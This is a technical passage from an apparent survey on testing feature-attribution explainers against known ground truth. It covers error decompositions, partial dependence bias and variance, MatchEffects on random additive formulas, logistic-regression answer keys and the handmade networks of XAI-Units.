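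For example, suppose the target is $x_1$, the network has learned $0.6x_1 + 0.7x_2$, and the explanation can use only one feature, with both features independent and of variance 1. The explanation closest to the network is $0.7x_2$. Its squared error on the target is 1.49, compared with 0.65 for the network, even though the explanation class includes $x_1$ itself. Here a direct control would be perfect, and the explainer would have made no fitting error. The explanation matches the target poorly because the network is faulty and the class allows only one of the network's two features.

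Charikar and colleagues also cover targets outside the student's class. For these targets, their bound has extra terms that shrink as the sample grows and another of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the squared distance from the target to the class. For F2, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is about 0.345, while the network's whole squared error is 0.044, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. The exact split for additive explanations is more informative.

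All of this concerns squared error, which suits regression better than classification. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to Bregman divergences, which include both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. They also assume a convex class at first. For other classes, they use weighted averages of $k$ strong models and get a similar result, with an additional error that vanishes as $k$ grows. An explanation that is additive in log-odds may need this second version, because averaging the probabilities from two such models generally gives a model that is not additive in log-odds.

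### Targets with real interactions

On F2, part of the error belongs to the model class. The limit of 0.345 for additive models comes from adding up the variances that no curve can absorb:

$$\mathbb{E}(I^{*2}) \approx \underbrace{0.111}_{x_1x_2} + \underbrace{0.007}_{|x_3|^{2|x_4|}} + \underbrace{0.001}_{\sec(x_3x_5x_6)} = 0.119, \qquad \sqrt{0.119} \approx 0.345.$$

The distilled explanation's fidelity error of 0.35 is close to this limit, but this doesn't show that the network learned the correct interactions. The fidelity error measures the size of the network's interaction, $\hat I$, plus the fitting error, so a network that had learned entirely different interactions of the same size would produce the same error.

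The network's own error settles the matter. For any target function it splits into

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat f - f^*)^2 = \mathbb{E}(g - A^*)^2 + \mathbb{E}(\hat I - I^*)^2.$$

The network's RMSE on F2 was 0.21, so the two terms add up to a mean squared error of 0.044. Even if the network's curves were perfect and all of this error were in the interaction, it would equal only 37 per cent of the variance of the true interaction. The network must therefore have learned most of the product $x_1x_2$, because missing that product alone would have produced an error of 0.111.

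The same figures limit how accurate the distilled explanation can be. Its squared error is 0.119 plus the error in the network's curves, which is at most 0.044, so its RMSE should lie between 0.345 and 0.40 if the fitting error is negligible. This is much worse than the network's 0.21, whereas on F1 the explanation was better than the network. In general, an additive student is better than its teacher when

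$$\mathbb{E}(I^{*2}) < \mathbb{E}(\hat I - I^*)^2,$$

that is, when having no interactions is better than having the network's version of them.

The same argument applies when the explanation includes pairwise terms, but the split of the error changes. Using the larger model class moves error from the model class to the network and the explainer, where a tester can address it.

### Checking a network's interactions against real labels

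One consequence of the split does not require a known target function. Replacing a network with its best additive fit removes $\hat I$ from its predictions. If the network's interactions are entirely correct, this raises the squared error on held-out labels by $\mathbb{E}(\hat I^2)$. If they are uncorrelated with any true interaction, as on F1, it lowers the squared error by the same amount. Write $D$ for the actual change. Noise in the labels cancels out, and

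$$b = \frac{\mathbb{E}(\hat I\,I^*)}{\mathbb{E}(\hat I^2)} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{D}{\mathbb{E}(\hat I^2)}\right).$$

The number $b$ is the scaling factor that brings the network's interactions closest to the true ones. It is 1 when the network's interactions have the right overall strength and 0 when they are useless. Tan and colleagues did not estimate $b$, but the 2018 version of their study contains everything needed to do so for two regression tasks.

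| Task and network | Network's error | Distilled explanation's error | Fidelity error | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals, large | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Bicycle rentals, small | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| Loan scores, large | 1.91 | 2.35 | 1.74 | 0.81 |
| Loan scores, small | 2.71 | 2.82 | 1.15 | 0.73 |

The large bicycle network's interactions have almost exactly the right strength, so the additive explanation leaves out real interactions. The small network's interactions are too weak, which is plausible for a network of eight units. For loans, the interactions in both networks are partly spurious or exaggerated, and we cannot tell from $b$ which. The calculation assumes that the distilled explanation is close to the best additive fit. The tree and spline explanations had nearly equal fidelity errors on both tasks, which supports this assumption.

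This is more useful than the fidelity error alone. The additive explanation of the large bicycle network has a fidelity error of 0.92, which shows that the network relies on interactions but not whether those interactions are real. However, $b$ averages over all interactions, so it could be near 1 even if the network has learned a spurious interaction that is small compared with the real ones.

### Errors that vary from one training run to the next

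The calculation so far applies to one network. For repeated training runs, statisticians divide the error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run.

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, apply the distinction to partial dependence. They begin with a researcher who trains a random forest on the records of 918 heart patients and finds that predicted risk rises with age, with a small bump at around 55. She cannot tell whether the bump exists in the population or only in her forest. To make the question precise, Molnar and colleagues define the true curve as the partial dependence of the function that generated the data. At a feature value $x$, the expected squared error of a trained model's curve is then

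$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[(PD_{f^*}(x) - PD_{\hat f}(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(PD_{f^*}(x) - \mathbb{E}_F[PD_{\hat f}(x)]\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_F[PD_{\hat f}(x)]}_{\text{model variance}},$$

where $F$ stands for the distribution of models that the training procedure produces. A third error arises because a program estimates the curve by averaging over a finite number of rows. Molnar and colleagues call this Monte Carlo error.

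Their 2023 definition attributes the model variance to the training data. The 2021 preprint by Molnar and colleagues also counts randomness in training, such as a network's initial weights. With a known function, a tester can measure both by generating a new dataset for every run. With real data, repeated fits have to share rows, which makes the curves look more stable than they are. Molnar and colleagues propose a correction for this.

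Heiß and colleagues extend this division to the curve that a program actually draws, splitting its error into four components. The table gives them for partial dependence, where $X_C$ denotes the other features and $n$ is the number of rows used to draw the curve.

| Component | Formula at feature value $x$ | When it is small |
|---|---|---|
| Model bias | $\mathbb{E}_{X_C}\big[\mathbb{E}_F\hat f(x,X_C) - f^*(x,X_C)\big]$ | the average trained model is right |
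| Estimation bias | $\mathbb{E}_F\big[\mathbb{E}_D\widehat{PD}_{\hat f}(x) - PD_{\hat f}(x)\big]$ | zero on held-out rows |
| Model variance | at most $\mathbb{E}_{X_C}\mathrm{Var}_F[\hat f(x,X_C)]$ | different runs give similar models |
| Estimation variance | $\tfrac1n\,\mathbb{E}_F\mathrm{Var}[\hat f(x,X_C)]$ | many rows |

The total squared error is the square of the sum of the two biases, plus the two variances, so the biases can cancel. For a centred curve, only interactions that involve the feature contribute to the estimation variance, which makes partial dependence very precise on F1. The large network's interactions had a variance of at most about 0.0064, so even with 100 rows the typical sampling error of a curve would be no more than 0.008. Practically all of the 0.12 reconstruction error must therefore have come from the network.

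Interval width and empty intervals can also bias an accumulated local effects curve. With $K$ equally filled intervals, the estimation variance is proportional to $K/n$ rather than $1/n$.

### An experiment with all the components

Heiß and colleagues measured these components on the wave equation, Friedman's function and the correlated function $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$. They trained an additive model with pairwise spline terms and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, each in a well-tuned version and a deliberately overfitted one. The datasets had 1,250 or 10,000 rows and noisy labels. They repeated every combination 30 times, with new data each time, and compared the curves with those of the true function at about 100 points. To isolate the estimation variance, they kept the trained models fixed, drew 30 new datasets and recomputed the curves on each.

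The next table divides the error of the curve for $x_1$ into its parts. The model is tuned XGBoost, trained on 1,000 of the 1,250 rows, and the other 250 were used to draw the curve. The parts sum to slightly more than the total because of a standard correction in estimating variances.

| Function and method | Total squared error | Squared bias | Model variance | Estimation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
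| Correlated, partial dependence | 0.301 | 0.289 | 0.012 | 0.0004 |
| Correlated, accumulated local effects | 0.047 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Friedman's, partial dependence | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| Friedman's, accumulated local effects | 0.141 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.074 |

For the correlated function, 96 per cent of the error of partial dependence is squared bias, so averaging over many training runs would hardly reduce it. The true partial dependence of $x_1$ is a straight line with a variance of about 1, and the error is roughly a third of that variance. Accumulated local effects had less than a sixth of the error on the same models. Heiß and colleagues scored each method against its own true curve, and the true curve for accumulated local effects varies more, so the comparison does not favour that method.

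On the correlated function, the two methods have almost the same model variance but different model biases. For partial dependence, the formula for model bias averages the model's errors over all values of the other features, including unlikely combinations, where boosted trees are systematically wrong. The size of the model's error therefore depends on how the explanation method weights it, and a model that is accurate wherever there are data can still have a large bias under partial dependence.

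One could just as reasonably blame the boosted trees as the explainer. The error of partial dependence was only 0.009 when the tuned additive model replaced XGBoost. That model's pairwise terms can express the target function, and it evidently extended the pattern correctly into regions with few data. Partial dependence and boosted trees caused a problem only in combination, which cannot be shown by dividing the error into separate causes, but only by changing the model and the explainer in turn.

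Models that predicted better did not always have more accurate partial dependence curves. With 10,000 rows, the overfitted XGBoost models predicted worse than the tuned ones, but their partial dependence error for $x_1$ was 0.10, compared with 0.18 for the tuned models. For $x_2$, the overfitted models had the larger error, 0.27 compared with 0.12.

On Friedman's function, whose inputs are independent, partial dependence was more accurate than accumulated local effects. More than half of the error of accumulated local effects was estimation variance, because the curve was drawn from only 250 rows. The variance estimates are sometimes unstable. For a few overfitted models, the estimation variance of accumulated local effects exceeded the total variance, even though it is only one part of that total.

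Heiß and colleagues also examined which rows to use for drawing the curves. Using the training data can in theory add estimation bias, but they found no consistent bias, and the larger number of rows usually made the curves more accurate than a small held-out set did. Cross-validation, which fits five models on different parts of the data and averages their curves, usually had the lowest variance. For the overfitted XGBoost models on Friedman's function, it reduced the variance of the partial dependence of $x_1$ from 0.112 on held-out rows to 0.046. This averaging helps only if the aim is to describe the function that generated the data. Someone who wants to know what one particular network computes needs that network's own curve, including its accidental faults.

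None of these models was a neural network, so the sizes of the components may be different for networks. Hooker and Mentch trained networks whose predictions differed from one another much more away from the data than near it. Model variance might therefore make up more of the error when partial dependence is used on networks with correlated features, and averaging over several runs can reduce that variance.

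## Testing explainers on models that are additive by construction

Heiß and colleagues had to work out how much of each curve's error came from the trained model and how much from the explanation method. A tester can avoid that calculation by explaining a model that is a known sum of effects. Whether the model is a formula or learned its effects from data, its terms are the correct explanation. Any mismatch between those terms and the explainer's output must come from the explainer or from the scoring.

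Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, argues that only tests on such transparent models can show that an error comes from the explainer. A common alternative is to delete the features an explanation marks as important and see whether the model's output changes. In one of Rahnama's examples, LIME correctly marks the body of a bird in a photograph, the tester deletes those pixels, and the network still predicts a bird. This result counts against LIME, although the fault may lie with the network, whose predictions on such altered pictures are unreliable. Tests that train a network on a known function also leave unclear whether the explainer or the network is at fault.

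### Random formulas with known effects

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, wrote a program that generates formulas at random. One formula of the kind it produces is

$$F(x) = x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + \frac{x_4}{x_1},$$

with $x_2$ and $x_3$ as dummy features. The formulas had between 2 and 1,024 features, of which up to 95 per cent were dummies, and their interactions involved two or three features each. The program used mostly powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms and products, with an occasional trigonometric function. The inputs were independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the number of rows rose from 1,000 for four features to 16,000 for 1,024.

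Every model in the test has the form

$$F(x) = \sum_j C_j, \qquad C_j = f_j(x_{D_j}),$$

where $D_j$ is the set of features in effect $j$ and $C_j$ is the amount that the effect contributes to one prediction. The explainers could query the model but had no access to its formula.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested five explainers: partial dependence, LIME, SHAP, SHAPR and MAPLE. The version of SHAP they used, Kernel SHAP, estimates Shapley values by sampling. SHAPR estimates observational Shapley values, which account for correlations among the features. MAPLE fits a linear model around each prediction, as LIME does, but uses a random forest to determine which rows count as close.

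### How MatchEffects compares an explanation with the model

These explainers return one number per feature, whereas an interaction makes a single contribution for several features together. To compare the explainer's numbers with the model's contributions, Carmichael and Scheirer designed an algorithm called MatchEffects. It builds a graph with the model's effects on one side and the explainer's on the other, and links any two effects that share a feature. Effects joined by a chain of links form a group. For each group, the algorithm compares the sum of the model's contributions with the sum of the explainer's. If both sides of a group contain exactly the same effects, it compares them one by one instead.

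For example, the model $2x_1 + x_2x_3$ has one effect for $x_1$ and one for the pair $x_2, x_3$. The explainer's number for $x_1$ links only to the first term, and its numbers for $x_2$ and $x_3$ both link to the product, so there are two groups. The table compares two explanations of the prediction at $x_1=0.5$, $x_2=0.8$ and $x_3=0.5$.

| Group | Model | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
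| $x_1$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.2 | 2.4 − 2.0 |

Explanation B is absurd, since neither feature can change this product by anywhere near 2. Both explanations still get a perfect score because MatchEffects cannot detect errors that cancel within a group.

Groups also merge easily. Adding the term $x_1x_2$ to the model connects all three features into a single group, and the sum for that group is the model's whole output. Any explanation that adds up to the prediction then gets a perfect score. Carmichael and Scheirer recognise this danger and limit the number of interactions in their formulas.

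They also measure how closely the effects in each group correspond. For each link, they divide the number of features the two effects share by the number that appear in either, then average over the links in each group and then over the groups. This gives 0.75 for $2x_1+x_2x_3$ and 0.60 after the merger. A comparison can therefore score 0.60 without testing any individual feature.

Comparing sums does have the advantage that the tester doesn't have to choose one split of the model as correct. As we saw with the AND function, the same model can be split into single-feature parts and interactions in several ways. Moving an effect from an interaction into one of its features' curves leaves the group's total unchanged.

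### Putting LIME and SHAP on the model's scale

LIME standardises the features before fitting its line, so its coefficient $\theta_i$ is the change in output per standard deviation $\sigma_i$. To turn it into a contribution, Carmichael and Scheirer calculate

$$x_i\,\frac{\theta_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Shapley values measure differences from the average prediction. For SHAP and SHAPR, they therefore add back the average of the true contributions in the group $G$:

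$$\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i + \sum_{j\in G}\mathbb{E}[C_j].$$

In the earlier comparison of explainers, $x_2^2$ had a Shapley value of −0.083 at $x_2=0.5$. Adding the average of $x_2^2$, one third, gives the correct contribution of 0.25.

The conversion for LIME works only if the effect is a straight line through zero. Suppose the effect is $(x_1-1)^2$, which also contributes 0.25 at $x_1=0.5$. Its slope there is −1, so the conversion would give an explainer that reported the slope perfectly a contribution of −0.5, which has the wrong sign. A straight line fitted to the whole range from −1 to 1 gives −1, which is even further off. In both cases the difference is in the line's intercept, which is not assigned to any feature.

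The scoring may also understate the accuracy of partial dependence. In an additive model, the partial dependence curve for a feature is the feature's own effect plus the averages of all the other effects. Carmichael and Scheirer describe a correction for averages only for SHAP and SHAPR, and they note that some curves in their plots have the right shape but the wrong height. If they scored partial dependence without a correction, they counted this constant difference as error, even though the method recovers the shape of each effect exactly.

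### Results on 2,000 formulas

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 formulas and discarded 16 that did not produce real numbers. SHAP had the smallest errors on the rest, but every explainer's error grew as the formulas gained features and interactions, and as the interactions involved more features.

They measured the error as the distance between the lists of true and explained contributions, using both Euclidean (straight-line) distance and cosine distance. Cosine distance depends only on direction. It is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

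The two distances can rank explanations differently. If the true contributions are 3 and 1, an explanation of 1.5 and 0.5 has a cosine distance of 0 and a Euclidean distance of 1.58. An explanation of 3 and 0, which misses the weaker feature, has a cosine distance of 0.05 and a Euclidean distance of 1. In the tests, LIME and MAPLE swapped places when the distance changed. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021), an earlier version of the study, says the choice between direction and size depends on the application.

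Some of the growth in Euclidean distance comes simply from having more contributions. If every contribution is off by the same amount, the distance doubles when the number of contributions quadruples, although no single contribution has become less accurate. Cosine distance does not increase in this way, but it also grew.

The averages cover different sets of formulas because the explainers often failed to return an answer. SHAP explained 91 per cent of the models, partial dependence 82 per cent, MAPLE 80 per cent, SHAPR 40 per cent and LIME 39 per cent. MAPLE and SHAPR ran out of time or memory. LIME usually failed on formulas that are defined only for some inputs. For example, a logarithm is undefined for negative numbers, which can appear in LIME's altered copies of a row.

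LIME seemed to improve as the number of features grew because, as Carmichael and Scheirer point out, the only large models it could explain were simple ones. They reasonably count a failure to produce an explanation as a limitation of the explainer or its software, but the average distances include no penalty for it. It would be fairer to compare the explainers only on the formulas that all five could handle.

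### Results on models of real data

Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models on real data, with some interactions included. Some were GAMs made of splines, and others were neural networks with a separate subnetwork for each effect. They chose the effects at random, provided the model's error on its task was acceptably low. They checked explanations against the trained model's own effects, so accuracy on new cases didn't matter and they could train on the full datasets.

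The datasets were Boston house prices, the COMPAS data on reoffending, FICO's credit data and the MNIST handwritten digits. The MNIST model was a convolutional network (CNN), the usual kind for images, whose first layer combined pixels only in pairs. The table gives the average cosine distances. SHAPR could not handle the categorical features in COMPAS and FICO.

| Data and model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
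|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO, network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST, CNN | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

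One column in the Boston data is calculated from the proportion of Black residents in each town. SHAP's curve for this column followed the network's true curve closely, with a typical error of 0.13 times the interquartile range. The error was 1.68 times the range for SHAPR and 3.04 times for LIME, which captured only the average contribution. MAPLE missed the effect altogether, so someone using it to look for racial discrimination would have found none.

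An explanation can make errors like these and still predict well, because a prediction depends only on the sum of the contributions. If two features contribute 3 and −1, an explanation that assigns 1 to each predicts the output of 2, although it gets the direction of one effect wrong and its cosine distance from the true contributions is 0.55. *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Guidotti, 2021) makes the same point about classifiers, that an explanation can lead to the model's decision for reasons other than the model's.

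Carmichael and Scheirer looked for this by correlating each explainer's faithfulness with the accuracy of its summed contributions. The correlations ranged from 0.20 for the FICO GAM to 1.00 for the COMPAS network, and four of the seven were 0.8 or higher. They conclude, correctly, that accurate explainers are not necessarily faithful. But with only four or five explainers per model, the correlations are weak evidence of how often an explainer has one property without the other.

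### Why SHAP could hardly lose

SHAP's near-perfect scores follow largely from its definition. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values of its terms. With the interventional version, each term's credit goes only to the features in that term, and it adds up to the term's contribution minus its average. Adding up a whole group therefore gives

$$\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i + \sum_{j\in G}\mathbb{E}[C_j] = \sum_{j\in G} C_j.$$

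Exact Shapley values would thus get a perfect score on every model in the study, however many interactions the model had. SHAP's errors show how well Kernel SHAP approximates those values when it samples subsets of features and replaces the data with 100 representative points. They do not show whether Shapley values divide an interaction sensibly, because MatchEffects does not score the division.

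This changes how we should read one of Carmichael and Scheirer's examples of failure. On the earlier formula in $x_1$ and $x_4$, SHAP's contributions diverged rapidly from the true ones as one feature approached zero, and the average cosine distance was 0.49. The two features form a single group that makes up the whole model, so the sum of their exact Shapley values, plus the model's average output, would have equalled the model's output everywhere. The deviation must therefore come from the approximation or the conversion.

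SHAPR's poor results surprised Carmichael and Scheirer, but on real data they arise partly because SHAPR estimates observational Shapley values. These share credit among correlated features, as the rule $1.8x_1$ showed, and such sharing counts as an error under this answer key. On the random formulas, the features were independent, so the two versions of Shapley values should agree and SHAPR's errors must come from estimation.

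The table is good evidence that Kernel SHAP can recover additive contributions from models of tabular data. It is weaker evidence against LIME, because LIME estimates a slope rather than an additive contribution.

### Logistic regression and naive Bayes

Other researchers have used simpler transparent models. Logistic regression predicts a probability, which is not a sum of effects, but its log-odds are:

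$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)} = w_0 + \sum_m w_m x_m.$$

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, took $w_mx_m$ as the correct contribution of feature $m$. They did the same for naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class and fits a bell curve to each one. Here the contribution to the log-odds is

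$$\lambda_m = \log\frac{\mathcal N(x_m\mid\mu_{1,m},\sigma_{1,m})}{\mathcal N(x_m\mid\mu_{0,m},\sigma_{0,m})},$$

which compares how well the value fits the feature's bell curve in each class. If the curves have means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 0.5 contributes 1 to the log-odds of the class with mean 1.

Rahnama and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and Local Permutation Importance (LPI) on 20 datasets, using each to explain the log-odds. LPI replaces a feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. Their main score was the rank correlation between the sizes of the contributions each method estimated and the sizes of the true ones. The table shows this correlation, averaged over the datasets, for three ways of scaling the numerical features.

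| Known model | Scaling | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression | minimum 0, maximum 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | by median and quartiles | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Naive Bayes | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Naive Bayes | minimum 0, maximum 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
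| Naive Bayes | by median and quartiles | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

For logistic regression, the best explainer depended on how the data were scaled, although the models predicted about equally well under each scaling. It also depended on the measure used. On standardised data, LPI had the best rank correlation, but LIME had the best cosine and Euclidean similarity.

Rahnama and colleagues suggest that the explainers make hidden assumptions about how the features are distributed. Another likely cause is the answer key, $w_mx_m$, which depends on where a feature's scale puts zero. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit moves the zero point and changes $w_mx_m$, even if every prediction stays the same. The Shapley value $w_m(x_m-\mu_m)$ does not change, so it can match the key on one scale but not the other.

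For example, they fitted a logistic regression to AND and got a weight of 0.422 for each input and an intercept of 0.69. When the inputs are 1 and 0, the model gives a probability of 0.75 that the answer is 1. That is wrong for AND, but the answer key only has to describe the model. The key assigns 0.422 to the first input and 0 to the second. If all four input combinations are equally common, the exact Shapley values are +0.211 and −0.211. Both answers are correct, because the key measures each input's contribution from zero and the Shapley values measure it from the average, but SHAP would get a lower score on the test.

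Standardising removes this conflict for numerical features, because their average becomes zero, but not for categorical features, which the study coded as columns of zeros and ones. SHAP's average for logistic regression was 0.67 on the six datasets with only numerical features and 0.28 on the other fourteen. LIME's average also fell, from 0.75 to 0.39, so categorical features must cause other problems. The choice of zero also does not explain why SHAP did best when the features were scaled by median and quartiles.

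*Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023) later used 40 datasets and added linear regression to the models tested. LIME and SHAP passed the test on linear regression but often failed it on logistic regression and naive Bayes. The failures on logistic regression are odd, because its log-odds are as linear as the output of a linear regression, and the explainers had access only to the function's outputs. The difference must therefore come from the datasets, the fitted weights or the scoring. LPI, which had led on rank correlation in 2021, was less accurate overall than LIME and SHAP in the 2023 study.

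### Coefficients, slopes and rules as answer keys

OpenXAI, a benchmark from 2022, uses the weights of a logistic regression as the correct explanation of every prediction. Rahnama and colleagues object that the weights describe the whole model and are the same for every row, whereas a local explanation should depend on the row. Carmichael and Scheirer object that neither LIME nor SHAP returns such weights, because LIME's coefficients refer to standardised features and SHAP's values are contributions to the prediction.

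The objection is decisive for SHAP, because a feature with a weight of 2 has a Shapley value of 0 whenever it is at its average, so a perfect explainer would fail the test. For LIME, the objection is mostly about units. LIME estimates a slope, and a linear model has the same slope everywhere, so LIME should return the model's weight once the units agree. Multiplying the weight by the feature's value instead gives how much the feature adds compared with a value of zero.

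Guidotti's test for tabular data uses slopes that can vary from row to row. It builds a classifier from a known formula, which may include sines and cosines. To explain a row, it finds the nearest point on the boundary between the classes and takes the formula's slope in each feature at that point as the correct answer. In the 2021 version of their paper, Carmichael and Scheirer object that a slope can be negative where the feature's contribution is positive. For example, the effect $(x_1-1)^2$ is positive but has a negative slope when $x_1$ is between 0 and 1. Their own conversion for LIME, which multiplies the slope by $x_1$, also gives the wrong sign in that range.

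Some tests use decision trees or sets of rules as the known model. The correct answer is then the list of features in the rule that applied or on the path to the tree's decision. If a rule accepts applicants whose income is above 30,000 and whose debt is below 5,000, the correct answer for an accepted applicant is income and debt. The list does not include how much each feature contributed, so an explainer that gives nearly all the credit to debt can still get full marks. Leaving out amounts also means that the test does not depend on units or on where zero lies.

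Rahnama and colleagues defend $w_mx_m$ as the only decomposition that a logistic regression uses. But $w_0 + w_mx_m$ equals $(w_0 + w_m\mu_m) + w_m(x_m-\mu_m)$, and the model's predictions give no reason to prefer either form. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025) point out that a single prediction can have many contradictory explanations, and they propose a way to score explanations without comparing them to an ideal one. For an additive model, it is enough to calculate from the known function what each explainer is supposed to return, and to score the explainer against that.

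### From additive models to ordinary networks

Carmichael and Scheirer argue that explainers that fail on additive models should not be expected to do well on typical networks, which contain more interactions. They add in the 2021 version that their test can identify poor explainers but cannot prove that an explainer is faithful to all models. Rahnama and colleagues likewise describe their tests as a sanity check for new methods. This is a sensible use as long as the answer key matches what the explainer is meant to measure; otherwise, the check can reject a method that works.

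It is harder to generalize from a good score to ordinary networks. In most of them all the inputs interact, so MatchEffects would put every feature into one group and check only whether the explanation adds up to the prediction. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that this would make the comparison meaningless, which is why even their image network could combine only two pixels at a time. Anyone who wants a known model with the layered structure of an ordinary network has to set the weights by hand or compile them from a program.

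## Networks with weights set by hand or compiled from a program

Researchers who set a network's weights themselves know both what the network computes and how. The random formulas of Carmichael and Scheirer have no hidden layers, so they can test only explainers that rely on a model's inputs and outputs. A network with weights set by hand has gradients and internal activations, so it can also test explainers that use them.

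Training a network on a known function gives less certainty about what the network computes than setting its weights by hand. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. Their network classified every training image correctly while using only the objects at the edge. An explanation method that correctly ignored the centre would have failed a test that assumed the network used both.

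### Small networks with one behaviour each

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark modelled on the unit tests that programmers use to check one piece of software at a time. It pairs seven generators of tabular data with handmade networks.

| Network | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | the output is a linear function of the features |
| Interaction | a categorical feature switches the weight of a continuous one |
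| Conflict | a categorical feature cancels the effect of a continuous one |
| Pertinent negatives | a feature affects the output by being 0 |
| Shattered gradients | a tiny change in the input changes the slope abruptly |
| Uncertainty | some features raise every class's score equally, so the predicted probabilities stay the same |
| Boolean formula | the network computes AND, OR and NOT |

The interaction network is small enough to work through. Suppose a continuous feature $x$ has weight 2 when a categorical feature $c$ is 0, and weight 5 when $c$ is 1. Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If $x$ stays between −100 and 100, one set of weights that works is

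$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-100c),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-100c),$$

$$y = 5h_1-5h_2-3h_3+3h_4.$$

At $x=0.5$ and $c=0$, both $h_1$ and $h_3$ are 0.5, so the output is $2.5-1.5=1$. When $c$ is 1 instead, the weight of −100 sets $h_3$ to 0 and the output is 2.5.

Lee and colleagues define the correct attributions by resetting features to 0, in a fixed order. Writing $M$ for the network's output,

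$$A_x = M(x,c)-M(0,c), \qquad A_c = M(0,c)-M(0,0).$$

At $x=0.5$ and $c=1$, this gives 2.5 to $x$ and 0 to $c$. Gradient times input gives the same answer, because the slope in $x$ is 5 and the slope in $c$ is 0. Shapley values measured from the same starting point average over both orders and give 1.75 to $x$ and 0.75 to $c$. The benchmark counts this difference in how the output is divided as error.

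The wiring matters too. The same function can be written as

$$y = 2h_1-2h_2+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+100c-100)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x+100c-100).$$

Every output is the same as before, but the slope in $c$ at our example point is now 300. Gradient times input therefore gives $c$ an attribution of 300. The Shapley values are unchanged because they depend only on the outputs. A handmade network thus tests a gradient method on one arrangement of weights, and another arrangement could produce a very different score.

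### Results by method

Besides the methods already described, Lee and colleagues tested two that compare an input with a baseline, here a row of zeros. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on the baseline and passes the differences back to the features. The table gives average errors on the handmade networks, plus one column for ordinary networks trained on the conflict data.

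| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Conflict | Conflict, trained | Uncertainty | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.061 | 62.9 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
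| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

In the conflict test, suppose one feature would add 3 to the output but another cancels it. The correct attributions are 3 and −3. The cancellation switches off the hidden unit, so its slope is zero and the gradient methods give both features 0. Shapley values would be 1.5 and −1.5, which are closer to the correct attributions. The gradient methods had smaller errors on trained networks than on the handmade one. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the conflict over many units, so some stay active.

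Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, but their errors differ greatly. Lee and colleagues attribute Kernel SHAP's errors to the linear model it fits. However, with enough samples that model's coefficients are the Shapley values, so more samples should remove most of the difference.

The test for pertinent negatives is meant to check whether an explainer gives credit to a feature whose value of 0 is informative, such as a heart rate of 0. But the reference attributions are computed by resetting features to 0, which changes nothing when a feature is already 0. An attribution of 0 is therefore scored as correct, although it is the error the test was meant to detect, and several methods got a perfect score.

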